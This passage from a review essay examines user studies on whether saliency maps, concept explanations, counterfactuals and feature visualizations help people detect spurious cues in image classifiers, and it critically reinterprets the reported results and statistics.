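Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective models using the maps. For the spurious model, that conclusion seems too strong for two of the three methods. With the gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating was two points lower for the spurious model than for the normal one. The maps probably contributed to this drop, because the same spurious model got a mean rating of 1.98 with SmoothGrad and 3.05 with Integrated Gradients, and its predictions can't explain that difference. With Integrated Gradients, however, participants rated the spurious model slightly higher than the normal one, so those maps didn't help.

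Integrated Gradients does seem to have picked up the background. For the computational part of the study, the researchers trained another network to separate birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. This network was right 97% of the time on backgrounds without any animal. They then compared its maps with an ideal map that marks only the background, using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. Integrated Gradients scored 0.70, SmoothGrad 0.63 and the gradient 0.62, yet Integrated Gradients helped participants least of the three. The comparison is loose because the two parts of the study used different networks, but it is a reason not to treat such scores as a substitute for asking people.

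The main gap in the design is that every participant saw maps. Some may have grown suspicious from the photos alone, because a chihuahua pasted onto a blue sky looks odd. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) make this objection to a similar dataset, whose artificial-looking images make it easy to suspect the background.

### Measuring known and unknown cues

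The 2022 follow-up by Adebayo and colleagues added a no-explanation baseline and varied whether participants knew what to look for. It used three cues: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The researchers planted them in hand X-rays, knee X-rays, and dog photos. A model estimates a child's stage of development from the hand X-rays.

To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they computed its spurious score, which is the share of answers that switch when the cue is added, as described in the opening section:

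$$SC_{c,j} = P\left(f(x + c) = j \;\middle|\; f(x) \neq j\right)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the cue, $x + c$ is the same image with the cue added, $f$ gives the model's predicted label, and $j$ is the label that goes with the cue. The 85% cut-off for spurious models and the 10% cut-off for normal models apply to this score.

The researchers then compared saliency maps from the two kinds of model, using three measures:

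- **Known-signal detection** is the similarity between a spurious model's map for an image with the cue and an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** is the similarity between the spurious and the normal model's maps for an image without the cue. A high value is bad, because someone who has only such images will see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm** is the similarity between the two models' maps for an image with the cue. A high value is again bad, because the normal model then looks as if it used the cue.

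For SmoothGrad and the tag on hand X-rays, the three values are 0.66, 0.39 and 0.55. Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. So the spurious model's maps of tagged X-rays are moderately similar to the ideal map, which is encouraging, but they are also moderately similar to the normal model's maps.

The middle value, a similarity of 0.39, is harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue, although the two models' maps of untagged X-rays differ enough that the engineer might seem to have a chance of detecting the flaw. The researchers may well be right, because two normal models trained from different random starting points can also produce different maps. But the study doesn't report the similarity for such a pair, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the flaw. Denain and Steinhardt's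 anomaly score accounts for this variation by dividing by the usual distance among normal networks.

A more informative variant of the false alarm measure compares the normal model's map of a tagged image with the ideal map for a model that relies on the tag. In each cell below, the first number is for the spurious model and the second for the normal one.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photos |
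|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On the knee X-rays, SmoothGrad's maps resembled the ideal map almost equally whether or not the model used the tag. On the dog photos, the normal model's gradient maps resembled the ideal map more than the flawed model's did. Large dark areas shared by two maps may raise all of these similarity scores and make the gaps look smaller than they would to a viewer. Even so, a highlighted tag seems to be weak evidence that the model relies on it.

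A larger computational study, *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), supports this. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a photo set. In the first, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the photos of each animal had it, and in the third, none did. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark, as their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it no longer predicted the animal. Yet all five saliency methods tested highlighted the watermark in all three sets of networks, including those that had never seen one in training. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, while whether it had predicted the animal during training explained at most 3%.

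These networks relied less on the watermark than a model with a spurious score above 0.85 relies on its cue, so the contrast might be larger for a more extreme flaw, though real flaws are often partial too. The result also casts doubt on reported successes in which a saliency map highlighted a watermark but nobody checked whether a sound model's map would have highlighted it too.

The blurred background caused the opposite problem. Even on images with the blur, the spurious models' maps scored only 0.13 to 0.35 for similarity to the ideal map, so someone who suspected that a model relied on the blur would have had trouble confirming it.

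### Telling people about the cue

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation other than saliency maps. One was TCAV, which produces concept explanations. The user collects images that show a concept, such as a hospital tag, and other images that don't. A simple classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations inside the network, which gives a direction that represents the concept. TCAV then measures whether moving the activations in that direction raises the score for a label. In the computational tests, TCAV revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not on the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. However, the user has to think of the tag before TCAV can test for it. A related method finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but its segmentation isolated the tag in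 only 25% of the examples.

The other kind of explanation shows the training examples that most influenced the model's answer to a given image. When the image is tagged, many of the examples shown for a spurious model are tagged too. Again, this helps only if the user picks a tagged image and notices the tag in the examples.

Two hundred people took part in the user study, which again used dog-breed models. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and left the other group blinded. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept explanations, influential training examples, or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, again from 1 to 5. These are the medians:

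| Explanation | Blinded, normal model | Blinded, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Blinded participants who saw only predictions gave both models a median rating of 4, so the predictions did not reveal the flaw. SmoothGrad lowered the median for the spurious model to 3. The difference from the control group was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Training examples lowered the ratings of both models, so they seem to have made blinded participants more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

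If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as flagging a model, a median of 3 means that at most half of the participants flagged it, so no blinded group had a hit rate above 50%. Among informed users of concept explanations, at least half flagged the spurious model and at most half flagged the normal one. Adebayo and colleagues count only this group as having rejected the spurious model.

They take this as evidence that even people who know about a cue need the right tool to find it. But the table can also be read less favorably for concept explanations. Informed users rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, the same gap as for blinded users of concept explanations and both SmoothGrad groups. Their rating of 2 for the spurious model came partly from rating both models lower. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so equal gaps may hide real differences. In two cases, blinded participants'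 ratings of the normal model differed significantly from the control group's although both medians were 4. Still, the medians alone do not show that knowing about the cue made people better at distinguishing the models.

Participants rated the spurious model higher here than in 2020, when its median rating with SmoothGrad was 2. The studies differ in too many ways for us to know why. The 2020 study replaced whole backgrounds, which are hard to overlook, and its participants had more experience with machine learning.

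### Detection and tolerance

These ratings also depend on whether people act on a flaw they have noticed. In pilot studies for their experiment, Sixt and colleagues found that participants judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. The same may have happened in the husky experiment. After the explanations, 25 of the 27 students named snow and three trusted the classifier, so at least one student must have done both.

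A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let $d$ be the share of people who detect the flaw, $t$ the share of those who would release the model anyway, and $w$ the share of people who refuse a model in which they have noticed no flaw. The share who refuse the flawed model is then

$$R = d(1 - t) + (1 - d)\,w$$

Suppose that $w$ is 10%. If 80% of people detect the flaw but half of them tolerate it, 42% refuse the model. If only about 36% detect it and none of them tolerate it, the result is again 42%. Adding a sound model to the experiment reveals $w$, provided that people are equally cautious about both models, but the difference between the two refusal rates is

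$$R - w = d(1 - t - w)$$

which still depends on tolerance. In the 2020 experiment, some tolerance would have been understandable. The spurious classifier could do well on the photos that participants saw, and a tester might reasonably think that a product with a known weakness can be sold.

Recent experiments on approval and trust have mostly used other kinds of model, and none of those discussed here repeats the image studies. They do show that ratings can depend on more than whether people detect a flaw. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP, on people without machine learning expertise. The better participants understood biased models, the less they trusted them, which suggests that trust ratings carry some information about detection. But visual design changes that made a model seem less biased raised trust even when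 comprehension remained high.

Explanations can also increase approval of a bad model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. All participants saw candidates' profiles and the model's predictions. One group also saw accuracy figures, and another saw these plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The added information was correct, but none of it helped participants judge whether the model was fair.

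People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, and 89.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 69.5% and 75.3% in the other two groups. They also trusted the model more than the group with the least information did. In that group, 12 of 28 participants reported a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the groups with more information, and nobody fully worked out the rule. The charts were not saliency maps, so the size of the effect may not carry over to images. But an irrelevant picture could plausibly reassure an engineer in the same way, and a comparison with a no-explanation baseline cannot separate that reassurance from the effect of what the picture shows. Separating the two requires a group that sees uninformative pictures.

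Having people choose between two models can reduce the role of tolerance, because someone who is relaxed about flaws can still say which model is worse. In another part of the LIME study, Ribeiro and colleagues showed online workers explanations from two text classifiers side by side and asked which would do better in the real world. The first classifier had 94.0% accuracy on the original test data but relied on cues such as author names, and its accuracy was only 57.3% on newly collected web pages. The second had 88.6% accuracy on the original data and 69.0% on the web pages. Most workers picked the second, even though it was less accurate on the original data. However, the engineer usually has only one model, and this experiment also had no group without explanations.

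Sixt and colleagues asked participants which attributes of an image were relevant to the model, instead of whether to release it. Neither of the two explanation methods they tested did significantly better overall on this task than a plain grid of images sorted by the model's output.

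## Working out which cue a model uses

If researchers ask people which cue a model relies on, instead of whether they would release it, the answers don't depend on how tolerant people are of flaws. Researchers can also mark the answers right or wrong, provided they know which cue the model uses.

### Two invented animals

Sixt and colleagues wrote an image generator, Two4Two, so that they would know which cue a model uses. It draws two kinds of abstract animal, Peeky and Stretchy, each with four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs always extends fully, while the other pair sits further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. The second pair's position is a number between 0 and 1. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48, so between 0.48 and 0.52 leg position alone doesn't identify the animal.

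The researchers planted two biases in the training images, one in colour and one in block shape. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a model could gain accuracy by using colour. Clear cases of Peeky mostly had cube-like blocks and clear cases of Stretchy mostly had round ones, but shape gave no information in the ambiguous range. Using shape was therefore unnecessary, though a model might still do so. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the label.

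To find out what the trained network used, the researchers changed one attribute of an image, kept everything else the same, and compared the network's scores. They counted how often the predicted animal changed. They also computed $R^2$, the share of the variation in the score changes that a straight line explains. It is near 1 if an attribute changes the score in a consistent direction and near 0 if the direction is random.

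| Attribute | Predictions flipped | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Posture: bending | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Posture: sideways rotation | 3.5% | 0.001 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Legs, colour and shape therefore counted as relevant, and posture and background as irrelevant. But bending the animal flipped almost as many predictions as changing its blocks did, and posture counted as irrelevant only because its effect had no consistent direction.

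Sixt and colleagues then recruited 240 people online, trained them with short videos, and showed each of them one of three displays about the same network. The no-explanation baseline was a grid of 50 images in five columns, which ran from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. A second group saw counterfactual images. The network was of an unusual kind that also runs backwards, which makes such images easy to produce. It turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\varphi(x)$ and computes its score as a weighted sum of them, with weights $w$. Moving the features along $w$ and running the network backwards gives a new image

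$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big)$$

whose score differs from the old one by exactly $\alpha\, w^{\top} w$. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, so participants could watch an animal change gradually as the network's answer moved from one label to the other.

The third group saw concept explanations, which were based on recurring patterns that software had found in the network's internal activity. For each pattern, the display showed five example images with the matching regions highlighted. The researchers did not test ordinary saliency maps, which cannot distinguish an animal's colour from the shape of its blocks because both occupy the same pixels. The concept explanations had the same weakness, and the researchers expected them to do badly.

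Participants marked each attribute as relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would give 50% accuracy on average. The researchers removed 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed that they had misunderstood the task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the remaining 192.

| Attribute | Image grid | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 86 | 100 | 46 |
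| Colour (relevant) | 59 | 82 | 32 |
| Shape (relevant) | 93 | 90 | 32 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96 | 79 | 19 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70 | 71 | 32 |
| All | 81 | 85 | 32 |

The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactual images is not statistically significant, but it combines two opposite effects. With counterfactual images, people correctly called relevant attributes relevant more often (91% of the time, compared with 79% for the grid), but they also wrongly called irrelevant attributes relevant more often (25%, compared with 17%). These extra errors all concerned the background, so people had not simply become more suspicious of everything.

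Participants had a reason to suspect the background, because it changed slightly in the counterfactual images. Sixt and colleagues measured the changes with a second network that estimates attribute values from an image. Across a full row of counterfactual images, the leg position changed by 0.66 on average, the shape by 0.62, the colour by 0.44 and the background by 0.045. In their written answers, 21 participants said they noticed the background change, and 12 of them concluded that it mattered. If a counterfactual X-ray for "arthritis" gained a hospital tag and became a little brighter, an engineer could likewise wrongly conclude that the model uses brightness.

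The concept explanations must have misled people, because accuracy was below 50% for every attribute. Many participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and on its own. One reasoned that the legs could not matter because the whole animal was highlighted every time. This expectation explains why people missed relevant cues, but is a weaker explanation for why 81% of the group given concept explanations thought the background was relevant. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34).

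Some errors came from how people reasoned, regardless of the type of display. Many people expected every image to fit the rule, and decided that colour was irrelevant because they could see some blue Stretchies among the blue Peekies. Most people who reasoned like this missed the colour bias. They would probably also miss a hospital tag that appears on most, but not all, arthritic knees. The participants also had a list of five attributes to check, while the engineer has no list that includes the hospital tag.

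### Learning to predict a biased model

People who know which cue a model uses should be able to predict its answers, and researchers can score these predictions without asking about any particular cue. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested people this way in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants studied five training images with the model's answers, and some groups also saw a saliency map for each image. All participants then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps. They did this three times and could look back at the training images during the tests. The researchers withheld the maps in the tests because a map can give away the answer without helping anyone understand how the model works.

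They measured the benefit of the maps with a utility score:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer for a new image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who has studied $K$ images with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who has studied the same images without them. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall utility is roughly the average of the scores after 5, 10 and 15 images.

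The team recruited 1,150 people online and analysed responses from about 240 for each of three tasks, roughly 30 per group. In the first task, a classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, as in the LIME experiment. The second used leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. The third used ImageNet photos of kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard network often confuses. In the husky and fox tasks, the model was wrong about half of the images, so people who simply named the animal would predict the model's answer correctly only half the time.

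The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last of the three tests. The uninformative map marks regions that stand out to the eye, regardless of the model. Occlusion covers parts of the image one at a time and records how much the score drops.

| Group | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Uninformative map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
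| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves, and Grad-CAM had the highest utility at 1.34. If a share $k$ of people have worked out the rule and always predict correctly, while the rest are right half the time, their overall accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2a - 1$. By this rough estimate, 68% of the Grad-CAM group had worked out the rule by the end, compared with 26% of those without explanations.

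The uninformative maps rule out the possibility that any highlighted picture would have made people pay more attention, which the LIME experiment could not do. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but this is less certain because the uninformative maps had a utility of 0.95 and 0.94 in two tasks and 1.02 in the third.

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave small but significant gains with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes. The researchers' explanation is that a saliency map shows which part of an image the model uses, but not which feature of that part. A viewer who sees snow highlighted can guess the cue, but one who sees the ears of both foxes highlighted still doesn't know whether their width, colour or outline matters. Consistent with this, maps were less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the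 two classes looked. This comparison covers only three tasks, which differ in many other ways, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

They also tested whether the most accurate maps were the most useful. A common way to measure accuracy is to remove the pixels a map marks as important and record how far the model's score falls. Methods that did well on this measure were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. In the thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel concludes from this work that saliency maps are enough to find biases in simple settings but fail in complex ones.

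The husky result need not contradict the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which blinded participants with SmoothGrad maps gave a model with a planted cue a middling rating of 3 out of 5. The husky classifier based its decisions on the background, which is a large, visible cue in a definite place. Participants in the husky study also had three rounds of practice, with many examples in which the classifier got the animal wrong. A husky labelled "wolf" is a strong hint that something other than the animal matters, and the map then shows where to look. The engineer gets no such hint if her model is right about nearly every X-ray she has.

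Participants in the husky experiment had to learn a rule but did not have to judge whether it was a bad one. As in the LIME experiment, they never saw a classifier without flaws, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

Concept explanations are one attempt to supply the missing "what". Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, cut images that the model gives the same label into many crops and record the network's internal activations for each. They arrange these in a table $A$, with one row per crop, and approximate it by a product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

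$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of activations that serves as a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each concept is present in each crop. The software then estimates how much each concept affects the model's output, and shows the crops that best represent the concept and a heatmap of where it occurs. In one example, a network labels a photo of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT traces this label to two concepts that the researchers read as "dirt", which is common in "shovel" photos, and "ski pants", which people typically wear when they shovel snow.

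CRAFT significantly improved performance on two of the three tasks in the benchmark by Colin and colleagues. This differs sharply from the result for concepts in Two4Two. One likely reason is that CRAFT ranks concepts by their estimated effect on the model's output, whereas the concepts available to Sixt and colleagues barely correlated with the output. Two4Two was also designed to be hard for any method that highlights regions. Concept explanations evidently vary too much to judge as one category.

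### Telling a flawed model from a sound one

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) included a sound model, which the husky experiment lacked. They trained two networks to detect buses and trains. One had correct training data. In the other's training data, every image labelled as containing a bus or train actually showed a car, van or truck, so that network learned to detect the wrong vehicles. Participants, all with some experience of machine learning, studied 32 images with both networks' answers and confidence. They then answered 15 questions, 12 about which network was more likely to be right on a particular image and three about which one to deploy at a station.

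Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the researchers tested an "oracle" map, which they drew according to simple rules. If a network detected a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle, or some rectangular region if there was no vehicle. If it detected nothing, the map highlighted a different object. When the networks agreed, the more confident one's map was brighter. Anyone who understood the rules could answer every question about an individual image from the maps. Half the participants with maps saw them only during training, and the other half also saw them during the questions.

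| Explanation | Maps in training only | Maps throughout |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% ± 9.1 | 48.9% ± 10.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% ± 8.9 | 66.7% ± 9.8 |
| Oracle | 72.2% ± 9.3 | 75.6% ± 8.9 |

Without explanations, accuracy was 67.8% ± 9.7. None of the six differences from this figure was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, not even the one for the oracle maps.

But the study had only 43 participants spread over seven groups, or about six per group. The reported margins of error match those calculated by treating every answer as independent (for example, 61 correct answers out of 90). One person's answers tend to be related, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Even with the reported margins, explanations would have had to raise accuracy by roughly 17 percentage points for the effect to count as significant. The study therefore can't establish that saliency maps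 are useless for choosing between models, though it does show that people missed information that was in the pictures, because the oracle group's accuracy was clearly below 100%.

Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the networks differed. Five of the twelve participants with oracle maps (41.7%) mentioned that one network mistook cars or other vehicles for buses and trains, compared with one of the six without maps (16.7%). With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

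A second task gave clearer evidence, which went against the maps. Participants had to predict whether blurring part of an image would change the sound network's answer. The simplest pattern was that if the network detected no bus or train in an image, it still detected none after blurring. Five of the six people without explanations described this pattern, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Some people with Grad-CAM maps instead proposed elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of similar colour. The maps seem to have drawn attention away from the pattern without measurably reducing the accuracy of people's predictions.

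A much larger experiment compared a biased model with a fair one, using loan applications instead of images. The 818 participants in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* saw charts explaining a model's decisions on seven applications and answered questions about whether the model was fair. The biased model approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. For one comparison, the researchers trained a second model to approve similar shares of men and women, and of older and younger people, and used the same kind of chart to explain its decisions to a separate group.

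People perceived more bias in the biased model than in the fair one, but the difference was only 0.33 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person who saw the biased model would give it a higher bias score than a random person gave the fair one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Changing only the chart's design shifted perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations, nearly as much as switching models.

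Some participants raised false alarms, considering the fair model discriminatory simply because sex and age were among its inputs. Understanding individual decisions better also only partly helped people see the bias. When the researchers added explicit numbers to a chart that had left people to infer each feature's effect, comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations but perceived bias by only 0.22. An engineer may likewise read every heatmap correctly and still miss the pattern across them.

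### Naming the patterns

In all these experiments, people had to infer a general rule from explanations of single images. An alternative is to change the model so that it has fewer things to explain. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, start from the fact that the last step of an image classifier is usually a weighted sum:

$$s_c(x) = b_c + \sum_j \beta_{cj}\, z_j(x)$$

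The score $s_c$ for label $c$ is a weighted sum of the features $z_j$ that the earlier layers compute, with weights $\beta_{cj}$, plus a constant $b_c$. In a standard ImageNet network, each label uses 2,048 features. The researchers refitted the weights with a penalty on their size that sets most to zero. This left about 20 to 30 features per label, while accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

One study tested whether a sparse model was easier to understand than a standard one. It showed online workers five features that a model used for some label, without naming the label, and asked them which of three photos matched best. Workers chose the photo that the model rated highest 63% of the time with the sparse model and 36% with the standard model, where guessing gives 33%. The kind of picture was the same in both conditions, so the gain came from simplifying the model. The sparse model used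 only 20 or 30 features for a label, compared with 2,048 in the standard model, so workers who saw five features learned much more about how it chose that label.

Wong and colleagues then used this model to look for spurious cues. For each feature, workers saw the photos that activated it most strongly from two classes. They said whether the photos shared a visual pattern, described it, and judged whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Using two classes was sensible because photos from one class share many things unrelated to the feature. Workers found, for example, that a chain-link fence counted towards "ballplayer" and water towards "snorkel". The researchers confirmed such findings by editing the patterns into other photos, which made the model switch its answer to those labels.

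But the researchers present these edits as representative examples, so we cannot tell from them what share of the patterns that workers called spurious would pass the same check.

For more than 30% of the sparse model's errors, switching off a single feature removed the error. In a further test, the researchers showed workers such misclassified photos, without labels, together with synthesised pictures of the features involved. Workers said that the top feature for the wrong label was present in the photo in 71% of cases, compared with only 17% for a randomly chosen feature. People can evidently recognise the pattern behind many errors once someone has found the right feature for them.

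In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) use models that first score an image for each concept in a list of nameable concepts, then compute an answer from these scores alone. Users can therefore check the whole list and flag concepts that should not matter, without first finding a revealing image. Six computer science graduate students did this for two models. One represents its concepts as patches of training images, the other as words such as "beach" or "hooked beak". Both models classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds, with a water or land background as the spurious cue, and pets as cats or dogs, with an indoor or outdoor scene as the spurious cue.

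The researchers tested whether the flags were useful by deleting the flagged concepts and measuring accuracy in the group of images where the model did worst, such as birds on an unusual background. They measured it again after retraining the model to rely less on those concepts.

| Model and task | Original | Flagged concepts deleted | Retrained using the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
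| Image patches, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Words, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 51.9% |
| Words, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 89.3% |

Retraining with the flags helped in all four cases, although the results varied a lot between runs. Retraining that ignored the flags helped little or not at all in three of the four, so the flags probably identified real spurious cues. Correcting a flaw is evidently harder than identifying it, since simply deleting the flagged words made the second model much worse.

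The students were not blinded, since their instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves and snow and told them that the researchers had added some potentially spurious words to the list. Two people who reviewed the same model agreed 98% of the time for birds and 82% for cats and dogs when they judged image patches, but only 51% and 45% of the time when they judged words. The researchers also gave the word lists to a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and retraining with its flags gave similar accuracy (58.3% for birds and 87.5% for cats and dogs). A reviewer can decide that a listed word such as "beach" is not part of a bird without looking at any pictures.

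Practitioners who debug a model usually have to produce the list themselves. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 practitioners do this in one-hour sessions. The participants took over a classifier for ten bird species from a fictional intern and had to decide whether it was ready for use. The researchers had planted several flaws. For example, every Gila woodpecker in the training photos appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did. The software showed SmoothGrad maps, error tables, lists of the features the model used for each species, and notes on what an expert would look for. Participants could also search for images with a particular feature.

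On average, participants found 3.5 bugs along with a suitable fix, and the most successful found seven. Two-thirds of participants did well overall. Those without experience in computer vision often did not know where to start, and some found one bug or none. Three experienced participants also found fewer than two, because they did not want to search for bugs by looking at the model's features. Some people misread explanations as confirming what they already suspected, and reported the wrong bug.

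It is hard to say how much the maps contributed, because Balayn and colleagues had no group without explanations, and participants could read "cactus" in a list of features without interpreting any heatmap. They also brought up four failures after the free exploration, so the average probably includes bugs that participants would not have found alone.

Participants were much worse at identifying cues that led the model to correct answers. The model recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, and it got them right because the test photos also showed water. Participants were looking for the causes of errors, so they did not consider that a correct answer could come from a flawed model until the researchers prompted them.

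## What people learn from feature visualizations

When a model gives right answers for the wrong reason, an engineer has no misclassified image to start from. Feature visualizations are attractive in this situation because they don't need an input image. To find a flaw with one, a viewer first has to understand what the visualized unit responds to, and most experiments with people have tested only this step. These experiments used networks without a planted flaw, so they don't measure how often people detect flaws. They are still relevant because someone who can't tell what a unit responds to is unlikely to notice that it responds to the wrong thing.

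### Choosing the image that activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested the visualization method from the Distill article on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from the mid-2010s. Each unit was a whole feature map, with its activation averaged over all positions. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to say which of two new photos also activated it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic or ordinary ImageNet photos. The researchers had intended the photos as a simple baseline.

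Participants were right 92% of the time with photos, the baseline, and 82% with synthetic images. Without any reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photos than with synthetic images and, when they answered correctly, 3.7 seconds faster. This first experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 replicated the findings. The second experiment also found no significant difference between laypeople and people who knew this kind of network. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, as readers of papers often do, accuracy fell to 73% with a photo and 65% with a synthetic image.

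An accuracy of 82% does not necessarily show good understanding, because the task was easy by design. Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how helpful the images could be at best, so they took the two new photos from the extremes of the unit's activations. Suppose a unit responds to dog snouts. The photo that activates it most may be a close-up of a dog's face, and the one that activates it least may be an empty beach. Someone who thinks the unit responds to brown fur, or to animals in general, will also choose the right photo. The task cannot distinguish these ideas, although the difference between them may be what matters for finding a flaw.

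Real photos may also have had an advantage that has little to do with understanding. The reference photos and the correct answer came from the same end of the same collection, so they probably looked alike in many ways, and participants could match them by general appearance.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how much the extreme photos mattered. They used the same task with two versions of a common network, ResNet-50, but replaced the most extreme photos with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which still activate the unit more than about 99% of photos do. Accuracy nevertheless dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. With real photos, accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

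The researchers found no sign that units respond to one thing at their highest activations and to something else at lower ones, which would have made the harder task unfair. The distribution of activations tapered off smoothly instead of forming separate peaks. People seem to have learned what a unit responds to most strongly but little about the rest of its behaviour. This is a serious limitation for debugging, because a hospital tag could influence a model through moderate activations that no reference image illustrates.

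The 2023 study mainly tested whether larger and more accurate models are easier to understand. There was reason to expect this because a larger network has more units, so it can more easily represent unrelated features in separate units, and models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. The researchers compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million adjustable weights to one with 89 million, including some trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

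With photos as references and the easy version of the task, people's accuracy was around 80% for all nine models. None was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and accuracy was somewhat lower for the newest types, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. A tenfold increase in size did not by itself make models easier to understand. Photos helped more than synthetic images for every model where the researchers tested both. Synthetic images worked better than usual for a network trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input, but photos still worked much better. The models are from 2022 or earlier and are small by today's standards, so these results may not apply to current ones.

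### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Supporters of feature visualization could reply that choosing between two unrelated photos doesn't test its particular strength. Dog eyes and dog faces nearly always occur together in photos, so photos can't show which one a unit responds to. A synthetic image should contain only what activates the unit. If so, it should help people predict how hiding part of a photo will affect the unit.

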